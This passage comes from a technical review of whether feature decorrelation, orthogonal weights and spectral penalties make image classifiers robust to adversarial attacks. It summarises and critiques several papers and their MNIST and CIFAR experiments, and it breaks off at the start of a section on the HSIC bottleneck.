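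Uncorrelated features don't necessarily have perpendicular directions, just as orthogonal weights don't necessarily produce uncorrelated features. Suppose pixel 1 has variance 0.01, pixel 2 has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The features $x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $x_1 - 0.1x_2$ then have covariance 0, but their directions are only 11° apart, and a small change to pixel 1 moves both. A decorrelation penalty would not penalize this pair, even though an attacker could treat it almost as a single feature. In a deep network, the effect of a perturbation also depends on how much the earlier layers stretch it before it reaches the features. Orthogonal weights are supposed to limit this stretching.

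### Low-rank features and small margins

*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) gives a more specific reason why using few directions might make a network fragile. The argument concerns the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point.

If a linear classifier can separate two classes, it can always lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges. Earlier work proved that under gradient descent the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ approach the direction that minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$ while keeping every training point at least a fixed score away from the boundary. The classifier with the largest possible margin minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone under the same constraint. Cross-entropy training therefore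 penalises the offset $b$, and the penalty is smaller if something other than $b$ can supply part of the offset.

Low-rank features offer such a place. Suppose that along some direction $r_k$ all the features have the same value $\Delta_k$. This direction contains no information about the class, but a weight on it acts just like an offset. The weight also makes $w$ longer and gives the attacker another direction to push in. Nar and colleagues prove that the resulting margin is at most

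$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible margin and $B$ is the learned offset, with the weights scaled so that the closest scores of opposite classes differ by 2. The directions $r_k$ are those in which the feature covariance matrix has eigenvalue 0, so lower rank means more terms in the sum.

Nar and colleagues conclude that a poor margin becomes more likely as the features use fewer dimensions. The bound is correct, but this conclusion needs a qualification because $B$ itself depends on the $\Delta_k$. With one training point per class, at $(11, \Delta)$ and $(9, \Delta)$, the best boundary runs halfway between the points and has a margin of 1. Solving the minimisation gives a margin of only 0.20 for $\Delta = 1$, but 0.71 for $\Delta = 10$ and 0.995 for $\Delta = 100$. When the constant component is large, a tiny weight on it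 supplies the whole offset and hardly lengthens $w$. The margin shrinks most when the constant component is moderate and the features lie far from the origin relative to the gap between the classes. Subtracting the mean from the features would restore the full margin in this example without making them more diverse.

Features after a ReLU are never negative, so their mean is usually well above zero and the effect could occur in real networks. Nar and colleagues measured the rank of the penultimate layer's features in a four-layer convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. When they trained it by gradient descent with momentum, the features had rank 2. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation, the first 20 of 84 principal components contained almost all the variance. But one direction is enough to separate two classes, so a low rank is less surprising here than it would be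 with ten classes.

Their remedy was to change the loss rather than to diversify the features. Differential training uses the differences between the features of opposite classes, so any constant component cancels. For a linear classifier, they prove that a logistic loss on these differences leads to the largest margin. In a deep network, the same loss did not produce a large margin in the image. A squared loss, which pushes every difference in score towards 1, did better. When classifying planes against horses, it reached 94.65% clean accuracy, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and was far more accurate under PGD and another gradient-based attack.

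The logistic version corrects the flaw that the theorem identifies in the last layer, but the image margin stayed small, which weakens the case against low rank. The squared loss probably succeeded mainly because it made earlier layers stretch perturbations less, as Nar and colleagues also suggest. They did not test whether higher-rank features would have helped. They also cite work in which projecting the inputs onto a low-dimensional subspace improved robustness, so removing unused directions may help as much as filling them.

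### How many robust features a data set allows

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) study what makes a single feature robust, without considering classification. A constant function is perfectly robust but useless, so they require the feature to vary over the data. Their bound depends on the geometry of the images, not on a network's feature covariance matrix.

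They begin by building a graph in which each image is a node and two images are neighbours if they are at most a distance $T$ apart. They then look for an assignment of one number $f_i$ to each image that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

subject to $\sum_i f_i = 0$ and $\sum_i f_i^2 = 1$. The two conditions force the feature to vary, and the minimisation makes it as similar as possible for nearby images. The solution is the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and the minimum is its second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$.

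An attacker who moves every image by up to $\varepsilon$ can change the distance between two images by at most $2\varepsilon$. The graph of the perturbed images therefore has at least the edges of the original graph with threshold $T - 2\varepsilon$, and at most those with threshold $T + 2\varepsilon$. If superscripts − and + mark the eigenvalues of these two graphs, the whole list of feature values changes by a Euclidean distance of at most

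$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}}$$

apart from a possible change of sign. The bound is small if the perturbation hardly affects $\lambda_2$ and there is a clear gap between the second and third eigenvalues. Two lists of length 1 can differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$ once the sign is free, so the bound says something only if the fraction is below 1/4.

The ideal case is two tight clusters of images. If images in the same cluster are at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, images in different clusters are at least $10\varepsilon$ apart, and $T = 6\varepsilon$, then the feature has one value on the first cluster and another on the second. No perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can connect the clusters, so the bound is 0.

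The later eigenvectors provide further features, all uncorrelated over the data set, and Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for the first $k$ of them together. Ten well-separated clusters allow nine uncorrelated features that are constant within each cluster and so perfectly robust. A tenth uncorrelated feature has to vary inside a cluster, so it differs between some pair of neighbouring images. In general, each added feature varies at least as much between neighbours as the one before. A data set therefore supports only a limited number of features that are both robust and uncorrelated, and a penalty that pushes a network to learn more uncorrelated features than this will produce fragile ones.

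A second theorem works in the opposite direction. If any function that varies over the data changes by at most $\delta$ under perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, then the spectral feature for threshold $2\varepsilon/3$ changes, under perturbations of size $\varepsilon/6$, by at most

$$\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{8(m+1)}{\lambda_3 - \lambda_2}}$$

Here $m$ is the largest number of neighbours within distance $\varepsilon$, and the eigenvalues are those of the graph with threshold $\varepsilon/3$. If the spectral feature is fragile, there may be no robust feature. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this is mainly of theoretical interest, because realistic images would be that close together only in an enormous data set.

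They tested the connection on MNIST handwritten digits. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they computed the spectral bound and adversarially trained a small network with 50 hidden units. After they removed one outlier, the bound had a moderate correlation of 0.52 with the network's error under attack, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in error between pairs.

In another test, a linear classifier on 20 spectral features did better under large perturbations than an adversarially trained network with 200 hidden units. But the comparison favoured the spectral features, because Garg and colleagues attacked the network directly and then reused the same images on the spectral classifier. They did this because calculating gradients through the eigenvectors took too much computation.

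### The case for a spectrum that decays

Neuroscience offers an argument against spreading features too evenly. Researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while showing them large sets of photographs, including 2,800 from ImageNet. The covariance matrix of the responses had an eigenspectrum close to $1/n$, so the second eigenvalue was about half the first and the third about a third of it. The researchers also proved that a very large population can't have a much flatter spectrum if its responses are to change smoothly with the image. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), including Kenneth Harris, who also worked on the mouse recordings, summarise the theorem and test its relevance to artificial networks in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*.

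According to the theorem, if the images vary in $d$ independent ways, the eigenvalues must decay faster than $n^{-(1+2/d)}$ as the number of neurons goes to infinity. Otherwise the code isn't differentiable, and an arbitrarily small change in the image can move the code disproportionately far. For large $d$, the limit approaches $1/n$.

A simple case with $d = 1$ shows why. Suppose the images differ only in the angle $\theta$ of an object, and the features come in pairs $a_n\cos n\theta$ and $a_n\sin n\theta$ for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Each pair has a variance proportional to $a_n^2$. When the object turns by a small angle, the code moves in proportion to

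$$\sqrt{\sum_n n^2 a_n^2}$$

Later pairs respond to finer differences in angle, so their variance counts for more in the sum. If the variances decay as $1/n^2$, every pair adds the same amount. A code with 1,000 pairs moves 32 times as far as the first pair alone, although it has only 1.6 times the variance. If the variances decay as $1/n^4$, the code moves at most 1.28 times as far, however many pairs it has. The sum stays finite only if the decay is faster than $1/n^3$, as the theorem requires for $d = 1$.

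By the theorem, a steep spectrum is necessary for a smooth code, but it is not sufficient. For the same small change in $\theta$, the pair $\cos 1000\theta$ and $\sin 1000\theta$ moves 1,000 times as far as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, even though it uses only two directions. The theorem also concerns infinitely many neurons, and no theorem of this kind sets a limit for a layer with 512 features. The chance that the answer changes depends on the readout as well as on how far the code moves.

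The biological evidence for an exact $1/n$ law is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques too, but from only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, a reanalysis of mouse responses, finds that two exponents describe them better than one and that the later eigenvalues decay faster than previously thought. Faster decay is compatible with smoothness, but makes it less likely that the brain spreads its activity as widely as smoothness permits.

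### Imposing a 1/n spectrum on hidden layers

Nassar and colleagues wanted to know whether a $1/n$ spectrum would make an artificial network more robust, so they added a penalty that compares each eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ of a layer with a target $\gamma_n$ proportional to $1/n$:

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \geq 10}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0, \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n} - 1\right)\right]$$

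Here $N$ is the number of units and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not constrain the first nine eigenvalues, and the tenth sets the scale of the target. The second term makes the penalty larger for a decay that is too slow than for one that is too fast. An eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, while one at half its target adds 0.25. A $1/n$ spectrum is still far from flat, with a participation ratio of about 34 in a layer of 1,000 units.

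Computing the eigenvalues exactly for each batch would be slow, so Nassar and colleagues computed the eigenvectors once per epoch on the full training set and used them to approximate each batch's eigenvalues. They trained the networks only on MNIST, with three random seeds and no adversarial examples. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and 40-step PGD, limiting how much each pixel could change.

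The first network had one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units with batch normalisation. The penalty made the network clearly more robust to both attacks and spread the variance over many more directions than ordinary training did, so in this case a more diverse layer went with a more robust network. Nassar and colleagues admit that the results were far short of the best defences of the time.

The results were more complicated for two deeper networks. One had three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the other had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units.

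| Change to training | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer | no effect on robustness | more robust |
| 1/n penalty on all hidden layers | more robust | more robust, about as much as with the last layer alone |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image | more robust than with any 1/n penalty | more robust than with any 1/n penalty |

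Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second hidden layer, which flattened its spectrum and made the fully connected network less robust than an ordinary one. Adding the penalty to the last hidden layer gave that layer a $1/n$ tail but didn't restore the robustness. A good spectrum in one layer therefore can't make up for a bad one earlier in the network, so studies that measure diversity only in the penultimate layer may miss the cause of a network's fragility.

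The gradient penalty, which limits the network's sensitivity directly, produced the most robust networks under attack, and their spectra didn't follow $1/n$. A $1/n$ spectrum is evidently not necessary for adversarial robustness, and the fully connected network shows that having one in the last layer is not sufficient. On images with random noise, the gradient penalty's advantage shrank, and the convolutional network did better with the spectral penalty than with the gradient penalty.

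The experiments by Nassar and colleagues do not show that $1/n$ is the best spectrum, because they used an exponent of 1 throughout and compared it only with ordinary training and complete whitening. Both attacks rely on gradients, so the tests can't rule out gradient masking. This is a particular concern with sigmoid units, whose gradients nearly vanish at large inputs. Later experiments that raise or lower the rank of the features provide a broader comparison.

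### Why whitening can enlarge perturbations

A simple example suggests why whitening can make a network fragile. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Suppose a layer has two components with variances 1 and 0.01. Whitening leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 along the second component grows to length 1, as large as the component's normal variation. Whitening also raises the participation ratio from 1.02 to 2, which makes the layer almost twice as diverse by that measure, even though it has gained no information.

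However, whitening doesn't limit what the next layer can compute. If the original readout weights are $v_i$, the weights $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,v_i$ on the whitened components give the same scores for every image. The boundary then stays in the same place, and an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. In the example, making the second weight ten times smaller cancels the amplification.

But training may produce a different readout. Suppose the two components have signals 1 and 0.1 for one class and −1 and −0.1 for the other, like the strong and weak features in the table of distances. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes. On the original components, those weights are proportional to the signals, which puts the boundary at a distance of 1.005. After whitening, both signals are 1, so the smallest weights are equal. On the original components, this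 gives the weak one ten times the weight of the strong one, and the distance falls to $2/\sqrt{1 + 10^2}$, or about 0.20.

Estimating the covariance from a batch is another source of amplification. Nassar and colleagues used batches 1.5 times as large as the widest layer, or 1,500 images for 1,000 units. Even if all the units were independent with variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance would be about 0.03, according to random-matrix theory. Whitening would then multiply activity along the corresponding direction by more than 5, when it should leave that activity unchanged. Some of the harm in their experiment may therefore have come from noisy whitening rather than the flat spectrum.

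Decorrelation penalties such as DeCov are milder because they don't equalise the variances. They could still cause a similar problem if the network lowers its covariances by amplifying small differences between existing features instead of learning new features that carry real signal. The penalty alone doesn't determine which of these the network does.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trace the vulnerability to the weights of individual neurons. According to their theory, ordinary training learns mostly good features but contaminates each one with a small amount of nearly every other feature, and adversarial training removes this contamination.

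The proof uses a simplified model of images, known as sparse coding. Each input is a combination of patterns from a dictionary of $d$ perpendicular ones, $M_1, \dots, M_d$, plus noise. Only about $k$ of the patterns are present in any one input, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the pattern strengths, with weights $w_j^\star$ of similar size for all patterns.

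In the model, a linear classifier is not robust to small perturbations. With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 27$, and all the constants that the theory leaves open set to 1, the classifier has to use all 10,000 patterns, so its weight vector has a length of about 100. The 27 patterns present in an image give a score of only about 1, so the boundary is only about 0.01 away. A ReLU network can be more robust because a threshold can silence neurons with weak responses, which removes the features that carry no signal in that image. Only about 27 patterns then affect the score, and the distance to the boundary rises to $1/\sqrt{27}$, or about 0.19.

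Ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network does not find this robust solution. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many of its neurons end up with weights of roughly the form

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

up to constants and slowly growing factors. The first term is a pure feature. The second is the dense mixture, which contains a little of every other pattern. It arises because each step of gradient descent moves a neuron towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and in this model every pattern correlates with it slightly. The mixture would build up even if training started from pure features.

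The mixture has little effect on normal inputs. In the numerical example, it contributes about 0.003 to a neuron's response, because an input contains only 27 of the 10,000 patterns and their contributions partly cancel. But an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes the response by about 0.027, roughly ten times as much. It shifts every active neuron in the same direction, so the shifts add up at the output. As a result, the network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data.

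The mixture depends on the data and barely on the random initial weights, so separately trained networks acquire similar mixtures. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that further training on adversarial examples makes the network robust while changing the weights by only a small fraction of their size. In this model, training against a one-step attack is enough to protect against every perturbation within the same Euclidean limit.

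Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training starting from those weights gave over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy, yet most neurons' weight vectors still pointed in largely the same direction. This is evidence that a small change in the weights can greatly improve robustness, but it doesn't establish that dense mixtures are the main cause of fragility in real networks. The proofs fix the output weights and raise the thresholds by hand, and natural images have much more structure than a sparse combination of perpendicular patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li also note that with some other kinds of data, such as certain mixtures of Gaussian clusters, ordinary training already gives the best possible robustness.

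The theory bears on diversity penalties, although Allen-Zhu and Li did not test any. The patterns in the dictionary are perpendicular and occur independently, so the mixtures don't come from correlations between them. But all the neurons acquire nearly the same mixture, so their weight vectors are no longer perpendicular. In the example, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.07, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. An orthogonality penalty would penalize this overlap. DeCov, applied to the activations after the ReLU on clean images, would hardly penalize it, because the threshold sets most activations to zero and the mixture has little effect on the rest.

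## Do decorrelation penalties give robustness without adversarial training?

Decorrelation penalties used without adversarial training usually raise accuracy under weak attacks, but the gains under stronger attacks are smaller or less certain. Researchers have proposed several of these penalties, which differ in what they diversify. A penalty that worked alone would avoid most of the computation that adversarial training needs, and the result wouldn't depend on the attack chosen for training.

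### Parseval networks and the Lipschitz constant

Parseval networks constrain the weights so that no hidden layer can enlarge a perturbation. The relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$, the smallest number $\Lambda$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \Lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ followed by a ReLU, $\Lambda$ is at most the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 can together enlarge a perturbation 58 times.

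Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, use the constant to bound the expected loss under attack:

$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L + \lambda\,\Lambda\,\epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $\epsilon$ is the size of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss itself, which is at most $\sqrt 2$ for cross-entropy when distances are Euclidean.

If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the largest singular value is 1. Limiting the length of the rows would not be enough without also making them diverse. A layer of 512 identical rows of length 1 stretches an input along that row by $\sqrt{512}$, about 23, while 512 perpendicular rows of the same length don't stretch it at all. Unlike whitening, orthonormal weights also can't amplify directions in which the data varies little.

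Keeping the rows exactly orthonormal would take too much computation, so Cisse and colleagues add a small correction after each ordinary weight update:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,WW^\top W$$

This is one gradient step on the squared orthogonality penalty. It changes every singular value $s$ to $s + \beta s(1 - s^2)$, moving it toward 1. With $\beta = 0.0003$, the setting used for CIFAR-10, a small deviation from 1 would halve in about three passes through the data if nothing else changed the weights. In wide fully connected layers, each step corrects a random 30% of the rows.

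Parseval networks scale down the output of each convolution, because a convolution uses each input value several times, once for every window that contains it. Residual networks add the output of a block to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every addition. Parseval networks replace this sum with a weighted average, using learned, non-negative weights that add up to 1.

The resulting guarantee is weak at the usual attack limits. Orthonormal rows prevent a layer from increasing the Euclidean length of a perturbation, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 already gives a length of 1.74. Even if the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 2.46, enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 8%. Only ordinary weight decay limits the final layer of a Parseval network, so the constant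 for the whole network may exceed 1.

### What the Parseval experiments found

Cisse and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them with FGSM. They measure the attack's strength as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, so a lower number means a larger perturbation. At an SNR of 33, the image's L2 norm is about 45 times the perturbation's. For a typical photograph, that is a change of about 3/255 to each pixel value, or about half as much if the ratio refers to the normalised images that the network receives. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

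| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | SNR 40 | SNR 33 | CIFAR-100, clean | SNR 40 | SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Orthonormal weights only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Full Parseval (with averaging) | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| One-step adversarial training | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
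| Full Parseval and one-step adversarial training | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Full Parseval training improved clean accuracy slightly and accuracy at an SNR of 40 by 5 to 11 points. At an SNR of 33, it added only 2 points on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training added almost 18. Training with orthonormal weights but without the averaging in the residual connections did worse than ordinary training at an SNR of 33 on both data sets. The benefit against the larger perturbations therefore depended on the averaging, which is unrelated to making features differ. On CIFAR-100, adding Parseval training to adversarial training lowered accuracy at an SNR of 33 by 12 points.

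The attack was also weak. An ordinary network still classified two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images correctly at an SNR of 33, whereas AutoAttack at 8/255 leaves such a network with no robust accuracy. Because FGSM takes a single step, these results can't show whether a multi-step attack within the same limit would have succeeded.

In a second experiment that bears more directly on diversity, Cisse and colleagues counted the directions that account for 99% of the variation in a layer's activations on CIFAR-10. They used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units. In the last hidden layer, the count was 56% of the number of units (about 1,150 directions) for the Parseval network, 0.4% (about 8) after adversarial training, and 0.5% after ordinary training. They did not subtract the mean from the activations, so a large average response may account for part of the low counts.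 The Parseval and adversarially trained networks were about equally robust to FGSM on CIFAR-10, so resistance to this attack evidently didn't require many directions.

Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, tested a modified version of Parseval training on an 18-layer residual network, with ten random seeds. They fixed the averaging weights at one half and corrected the whole weight matrix at every step. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose again. They attacked the networks with FGSM and with DeepFool, which searches over several steps for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the answer. The networks most robust to both attacks combined Parseval training with the paper's own penalty, which discourages abrupt changes between consecutive layers in the similarity of images from different classes.

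In a different test, Lassance and colleagues switched off 40% of the units at random after each block, and the accuracy of Parseval networks fell below that of ordinary networks. One possible reason is that features with less overlap leave fewer substitutes when some of them are removed.

### Penalising only the largest stretch

The orthonormality constraint does two things at once, since it limits stretching and also makes the rows differ. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, keep only the first. They want features that stay robust when someone later trains a new classification head on them, so their penalty covers every layer except the head:

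$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2\big(W^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. A weight matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 1 receives the same penalty as an orthonormal one, even though all its features are proportional to one another before the nonlinearity.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the distance $\Delta_x$ to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose $\Phi(x)$ are the penultimate features, $w_c$ is the head's weight vector for the correct class and $w_k$ that for the class which the attacker reaches. For perturbations up to a chosen radius,

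$$\Delta_x \ge \frac{(w_c - w_k)\cdot\Phi(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|}\cdot\frac{1}{\max_y \|\nabla\Phi(y)\|}$$

where $y$ ranges over all inputs within that radius. The first factor is the distance from the features to the boundary between the two classes. The second accounts for how much the layers below can stretch a perturbation before it reaches the features. The stretch is at most the product of the largest singular values, and Yang and colleagues replace the product with a sum because it is easier to optimise.

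A network can lower this penalty, like the DeCov loss, without becoming more robust. Dividing all features by ten divides both the distance in feature space and the stretch by ten, which leaves the bound unchanged. In a toy problem with four data points, the head's weights grew while the penalty kept the hidden weights small. But the decision boundary also moved further from the points, so the penalty did more than rescale the features.

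Yang and colleagues measured robustness with the Tangent Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It adds noise to an image until the label changes, finds the decision boundary by binary search and then moves along the boundary towards the original image for 40 rounds. It uses no gradients from the network, so ordinary gradient masking can't stop it. The distance it finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance that would change the label.

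A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the penalty had higher clean accuracy and a larger average distance than one trained without it. Penalising the head as well gave nearly the same result. On MNIST, the penalty increased the distance for a network with one hidden layer but slightly lowered its clean accuracy. The largest gains came from transfer. ResNet-50 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 all reached about 96% clean accuracy, but those trained on ImageNet with the penalty were substantially more robust. Using the penalty during fine-tuning usually made the networks less robust.

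They also tried the spectral penalty with Barlow Twins, whose loss already decorrelates features. They trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty, then fitted a logistic-regression head to its features. With the penalty, accuracy and average distance to the decision boundary improved only slightly, mainly because the most vulnerable images moved further from the boundary. Both networks were trained with the Barlow Twins loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether decorrelation itself helped. It does suggest that decorrelated features still benefit slightly from a limit on stretching, but that the limit doesn't make them a strong defence. None of these experiments includes accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit or a comparison with adversarial training.

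### Decorrelated weights and suppressed channels

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a Weight Decorrelation Loss in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of DNNs via Weight Decorrelation in Training*. They motivate it by analogy with physical chemistry, where greater disorder can make a system more stable, and say it disrupts the ordered structure of the feature space. The analogy doesn't explain why the decision boundary should move away from the images, and decorrelated weights don't guarantee decorrelated features.

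They report substantial improvements on five data sets under white-box and black-box attacks, with the best results when they combined the loss with Gaussian noise. The noise makes those results harder to interpret. If it stays on at test time, every gradient an attacker computes is partly random. A fair attack has to average over many random draws, and a standard attack could fail only because it doesn't.

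Group-wise inhibition acts on activations. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Group-wise Inhibition based Feature Regularization for Robust Classification*, argue that convolutional networks rely on the most telling part of an image and ignore the rest. Their method, TENET, makes the network practise without its favourite evidence. Each training step has five stages:

1. The network computes its feature maps, and a clustering procedure sorts the channels into six groups with similar maps.
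2. The gradient of the predicted class's score indicates how much each channel matters. Averaging the weighted maps within a group gives a map $m$ of where that group supports the prediction.
3. TENET multiplies the group's features by $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 where $m = 0$ and about 0.05 where $m = 3$. It sets groups with negative importance to zero.
4. The classifier makes a second prediction from these suppressed features.
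5. The weights change to lower the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the loss on the second prediction. An extra term discourages all six groups from being active at the same place.

The extra term is much weaker than a decorrelation penalty because it is zero wherever even one group is inactive. Liu and colleagues don't measure covariance or rank; they judge diversity from heat maps, which show a bird's wings, head and tail all contributing to the answer.

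On CIFAR-10, TENET raised the clean accuracy of a ResNeXt-29 from 94.28% to 96.11%, about the same as with Cutout, a simple augmentation that masks random squares of the image. Accuracy rose from 27.19% to 38.95% under FGSM at 8/255, and from 5.85% to 8.72% under a seven-step PGD attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 14.07% to 21.29% under FGSM and from 4.04% to 5.38% under PGD. The CIFAR-10 gain was almost 12 points under FGSM, which takes one step, but only 3 points under PGD, which took seven smaller steps with half the perturbation limit, so most of the apparent robustness was resistance to a crude attack.

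TENET helped more when Liu and colleagues added it to a fast form of adversarial training. Accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 57.18% to 62.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.83% to 36.87% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 baseline is already high for training without extra data, so an AutoAttack result would be a useful check, but they tested only FGSM and PGD. They also don't report clean accuracy for these networks, so it may have fallen as robustness improved.

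### Diverse gradients in a Bayesian network

In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, the diversity is in the direction of the gradient with respect to the image. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, use a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for its weights and draws new weights each time it runs. To save computation, only about the last quarter of the network is random. For each image they take ten draws and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, scaled to length 1 and written $u$. They then combine up to three penalties:

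- The mean penalty, $\sum_d (\mathbb{E}[u_d])^2$, is 1 if all draws have the same gradient direction and 0.1 if the ten directions are perpendicular.
- The variance penalty, $\sum_d (\mathrm{Var}[u_d] - 1/D)^2$, encourages equal variance in each of the $D$ pixel values.
- The non-sparse penalty, $-\mathbb{E}[\|u\|_1]$, rewards a gradient that spreads over many pixels.

The mean penalty plausibly helps. If ten draws have equally long, perpendicular gradients, the gradient of their average output is about a third as long as each draw's gradient, so a small perturbation changes the average less.

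The non-sparse penalty is harder to justify as a defense against the attacks in the paper. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can change the score by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which this penalty increases. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, the absolute entries of a gradient of length 1 sum to 1 if the gradient sits on a single pixel and 28 if it is spread evenly. The penalty ignores the length of the gradient, so it doesn't compensate by making the network less sensitive overall. It would suit a defense against an attacker who can change only a few pixels.

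On MNIST, all the networks had over 99% accuracy on clean images. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The black-box attack used published adversarial examples that other researchers had made on another network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.8 | 2.6 | 57.8 |
| Bayesian network | 55.2 | 0.9 | 56.4 |
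| Mean penalty | 93.0 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| Mean and non-sparse penalties | 96.3 | 94.0 | 54.3 |
| All three penalties | 97.2 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| Bayesian network, stored adversarial examples | 40.0 | 2.1 | 93.6 |
| All three penalties, stored adversarial examples | 97.4 | 94.5 | 90.6 |

A network trained with all three penalties kept 95.8% accuracy under PGD but only 59.8% on adversarial examples transferred from a different network, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues infer that the penalties tend to mask gradients. Against the transferred examples, the network with all three penalties was hardly more accurate than an ordinary network, and one trained without the variance penalty was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network.

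They then added stored adversarial examples, computed once on an ordinary network, to the training data. Accuracy on transferred examples rose above 90%, and they concluded that this largely solved the problem. The table supports a less favourable reading, because stored examples without the penalties gave 93.6% on transferred examples but 2.1% under PGD. High accuracy on transferred examples therefore doesn't prove robustness. In the last row, the stored examples may explain the good score on transferred examples, and masked gradients may explain the good score under PGD.

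For CIFAR-10, Bender and colleagues made the final layers of a VGG16 network Bayesian and allowed changes of up to 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The mean and non-sparse penalties raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 5.9% for an ordinary VGG16 to 47.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.4%. Accuracy on transferred examples was 55.2%, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary network. Because the transferred examples were less effective than PGD, Bender and colleagues concluded that the CIFAR-10 networks didn't suffer from masking.

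The paper's test with larger perturbation limits casts doubt on this conclusion for the version with stored examples. That network had 73.2% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.015 and 73.0% at 0.07, or about 18/255. Raising the limit more than fourfold should let the attack find many more adversarial examples, so the flat accuracy suggests that the attack isn't working. Without the stored examples, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 34.3%, so that version doesn't show this particular warning sign. An adaptive attack on either version would have to average gradients over many draws and start from transferred examples as well as from the original image.

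### The HSIC bottleneck removes information instead

The HSIC bottleneck follows nearly the opposite principle, because it tries to make each layer forget whatever in the image doesn't help to predict the label. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add two terms for every layer $Z_j$ to the ordinary loss:

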